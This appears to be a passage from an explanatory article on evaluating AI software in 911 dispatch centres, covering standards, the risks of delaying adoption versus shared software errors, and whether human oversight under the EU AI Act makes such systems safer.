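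One of NTIA's examples is Monterey County, California, where AI received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 without a call taker. The county's 911 director described this as a 30.31% improvement in efficiency, which is another measure of workload rather than safety.

APCO announced a best-practice standard for AI in emergency centres in October 2025. By autumn 2026, APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* listed a working group but no finished text. The planned topics include training, cybersecurity, legal questions and implementation. Performance testing isn't named, though it could come under implementation. In June 2026, APCO also announced a partnership to put its call-taking protocols into a company's AI product. The partnership may give APCO useful experience, but it is another reason for a centre to want an auditor with no stake in the outcome.

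APCO and NENA have published a quality assurance standard with expanded guidance on AI and automation, according to APCO International's *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST has drafted templates for describing AI models and datasets, which it hopes will become a voluntary standard. A common template could make it harder for vendors to report a success rate without its denominator.

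### How good is the present service?

Supporters of faster adoption object that nobody demands 14 months of perfect results from a new dispatcher. Human dispatchers miss emergencies too, and delaying adoption can lead to deaths. APCO International's *APCO Hosts First AI Summit* reports that a panel of call takers described AI as imperfect, "just like humans". Ramos, a California police chief, argues in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that the existing model can't meet rising demand indefinitely. He also warns that rushed adoption could delay responses and cause preventable harm, and he recommends introducing AI in phases.

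Some invented figures illustrate the harm that waiting could do. Suppose the software's advice would help dispatchers recognise another 5% of the city's cardiac arrests, or about 128 a year. A 14-month delay would leave about 149 of them unrecognised. If recognition raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, the delay would lead to about 15 more deaths. But this assumes that the software works. Copenhagen's trial found no significant improvement, and faulty software could itself cause deaths.

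A software error can also affect far more calls than one dispatcher's error. Suppose a centre has 40 dispatchers who take equal numbers of calls, and each has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new rule for asthma. Software that replaced them has the same 1% chance. On average, 1% of asthma calls go wrong either way. But one confused dispatcher would mishandle only 2.5% of asthma calls, whereas the software would mishandle all of them, possibly in every city that had installed the same update.

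If a dispatch system makes the same error on every asthma call, the error is easier to notice than one dispatcher's occasional lapse, and a single correction can fix it everywhere. A centre benefits from this only if its monitoring detects the error quickly and the centre can return to the previous version of the system.

The present service is therefore a fair benchmark for average performance, as long as the centre tests it and the software on the same calls and includes the time that callers now spend waiting, but it is a poor guide to how much damage one fault might do. A centre can reduce the harm from delaying adoption by letting the software advise dispatchers after a shorter test, while it collects the evidence needed to let the software act alone. This is reasonable if dispatchers can easily ignore the advice and the centre checks whether they do so when it is wrong.

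### Does a human in the loop make the system safe?

Many agencies answer safety concerns by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The AI Act also relies partly on people. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, those overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) define in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* as the tendency to rely too much on AI outputs.

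A tired dispatcher may give in to the bias despite knowing about it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". The two randomized trials suggest that dispatchers can rely on a system too little or too much. In Copenhagen, they missed some arrests despite correct alerts, and in Sweden, they followed low-confidence advice almost as often as high-confidence advice.

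A person can also add errors. If e is the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that dispatchers correct, and w the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overrule, then

failure rate with oversight = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose the software is wrong on 1% of calls and dispatchers correct 90% of its errors. If they wrongly overrule 0.5% of its correct decisions, the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.6%. If they wrongly overrule 1%, it rises to 1.09%, slightly worse than the software alone.

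Oversight is much harder to justify by this measure if the software really succeeds on 99.99% of calls. If dispatchers wrongly overruled 0.5% of its correct decisions, failures would be about 50 times as frequent as with the software alone.

The formula treats all failures as equally harmful, which is unfair to the dispatchers. Many of their wrong decisions to overrule the system would send an ambulance from a minute further away, while the system errors they correct might include a cardiac arrest coded as a faint. The centre should weight both kinds of error by harm. It could also let dispatchers raise a priority freely but require a second person's agreement to lower one, accepting some over-triage.

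The centre needs to measure both c and w. It could plant 100 wrong recommendations among correct ones in a simulated shift. If dispatchers caught 90 of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 82% to 95%. The true rate on a busy night is probably lower, because people pay more attention when they know they are in an exercise.

Article 14 also requires a "stop" button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state. Switching off a factory press usually makes it safe, but emergency calls keep coming after dispatch software stops. The button therefore makes callers safer only if enough trained people are ready to take their calls.
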